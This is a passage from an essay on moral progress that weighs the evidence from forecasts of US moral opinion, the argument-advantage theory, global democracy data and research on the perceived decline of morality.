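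Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson published such a forecast in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (2022), before the next survey came out. They predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of 60 issues, while guessing would have got about half right. By their measure, the forecast had only about 9% less error than a forecast of no change, and it did no better than extending past trends. It did better than past trends after they left out 14 issues connected with the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol, but they had not planned this step in advance. The pandemic also made this first attempt harder, because it forced the survey to switch from interviews to the internet, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. If opinions drifted at random, neither past trends nor argument advantage would have helped predict them, so the result is modest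 evidence against drift in the United States.

The theory has also had some success elsewhere. In *Opinion Trends on Moral Issues in the United States*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) compared 98 American issues with 108 British ones and found very similar trends. In Brazil, Souza found a correlation of 0.46 between argument advantage and the change in opinion. This estimate rests on only 24 issues, five of them with data from just four years, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.73. Strimling also helped supervise Souza's thesis, so it was not an independent replication.

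None of these tests of opinion trends covers a country in Asia or Africa, where Jackson and Medvedev found little change on the most divergent questions. The theory applies only where people can speak freely and some are liberals, and it predicts slower change where liberals are few. That might explain why opinion hasn't changed in some countries, but it doesn't obviously explain why Pakistanis came to value obedience more.

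### Is the direction evidence of truth?

In free societies where liberals and conservatives argue, moral opinion does seem to have a direction. But the process that Strimling and his colleagues describe would work whether or not harm and fairness are what really matter morally. Suppose that ten friends regularly eat together, and that three are vegetarians while the others eat anything. Their shared meals will probably become mostly vegetarian, even if the other seven learn nothing new about food. In the same way, opinion moves toward harm and fairness because some people accept only arguments based on those values, while the rest accept those arguments as well as others. If the first group had cared only about purity and authority, the same process would have moved opinion toward those values instead.

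*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) found support for this difference in what persuades people, in an experiment with 375 people and nine moral issues. A realist can reply that perhaps everyone accepts arguments about harm because harm obviously matters, whereas people disagree about purity because it matters less or not at all. This explanation is reasonable and fits the surveys in which people from very different cultures condemned hurting someone harmless. But Street would trace our concern about harm to natural selection, and nothing in the opinion data counts against her. The data do support Huemer on a narrower point, since moral arguments seem to affect which opinions spread, so the trend is not just a by-product of rising incomes.

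### The spread of democracy

Recent data do not support Huemer's confidence that democracy would take over the globe. The V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg that rates every country's political system, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies were in the majority. About 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies.

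Liberal attitudes did not predict where democracy would gain or lose ground. *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* identifies 37 countries whose people had more emancipative values in 2013 than one would expect from their political systems, and which should therefore have become more democratic. By 2020 only seven had done so, and nine had become less democratic. (The exact counts are doubtful, because the appendix lists Japan, Pakistan and the Philippines both among the countries that should have become more democratic and among those that should have become less so.)

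Huemer could answer that his premise concerns attitudes, and that a president can pack the courts without persuading anyone that democracy is wrong. This is fair, but if politics can end a democracy without a change in moral opinion, it can also create one that way. Many countries became democracies after losing a war or after the Soviet Union stopped supporting their governments. Huemer therefore can't use the earlier spread of democracy as evidence of changing attitudes without checking what people thought at the time.

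### The belief that morals are declining

Most people don't think they are living through an age of moral progress. In 2023 the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert showed that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and have believed so for at least 70 years. They attribute the decline both to individuals becoming less moral as they age and to younger generations being less moral than their elders.

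Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at surveys that had asked people about their contemporaries, for example whether others had treated them with respect the day before. If kindness and honesty had been declining for decades, the answers should have become more negative. On the whole they hadn't, so Mastroianni and Gilbert concluded that the decline is an illusion. They suggest that people hear more about bad behaviour than good, which makes the present look bad, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better. As this explanation predicts, people saw less decline, or none, when asked about people they knew well or about the time before they were born.

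The surveys can't rule out real change, because people's standards may also have changed. Someone who expects more respect than her grandmother did might give the same answer as her grandmother even if others treated her better that day. The findings also concern everyday decency more than beliefs about slavery or women's rights. A person can consistently think that people used to be more honest with their neighbours but were badly wrong about race.

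Still, Mastroianni and Gilbert's explanation gives us a reason to distrust our impressions of moral change. We can think everyday kindness has declined when it has stayed the same, and we can also mistake a shift toward our own moral beliefs for moral improvement.
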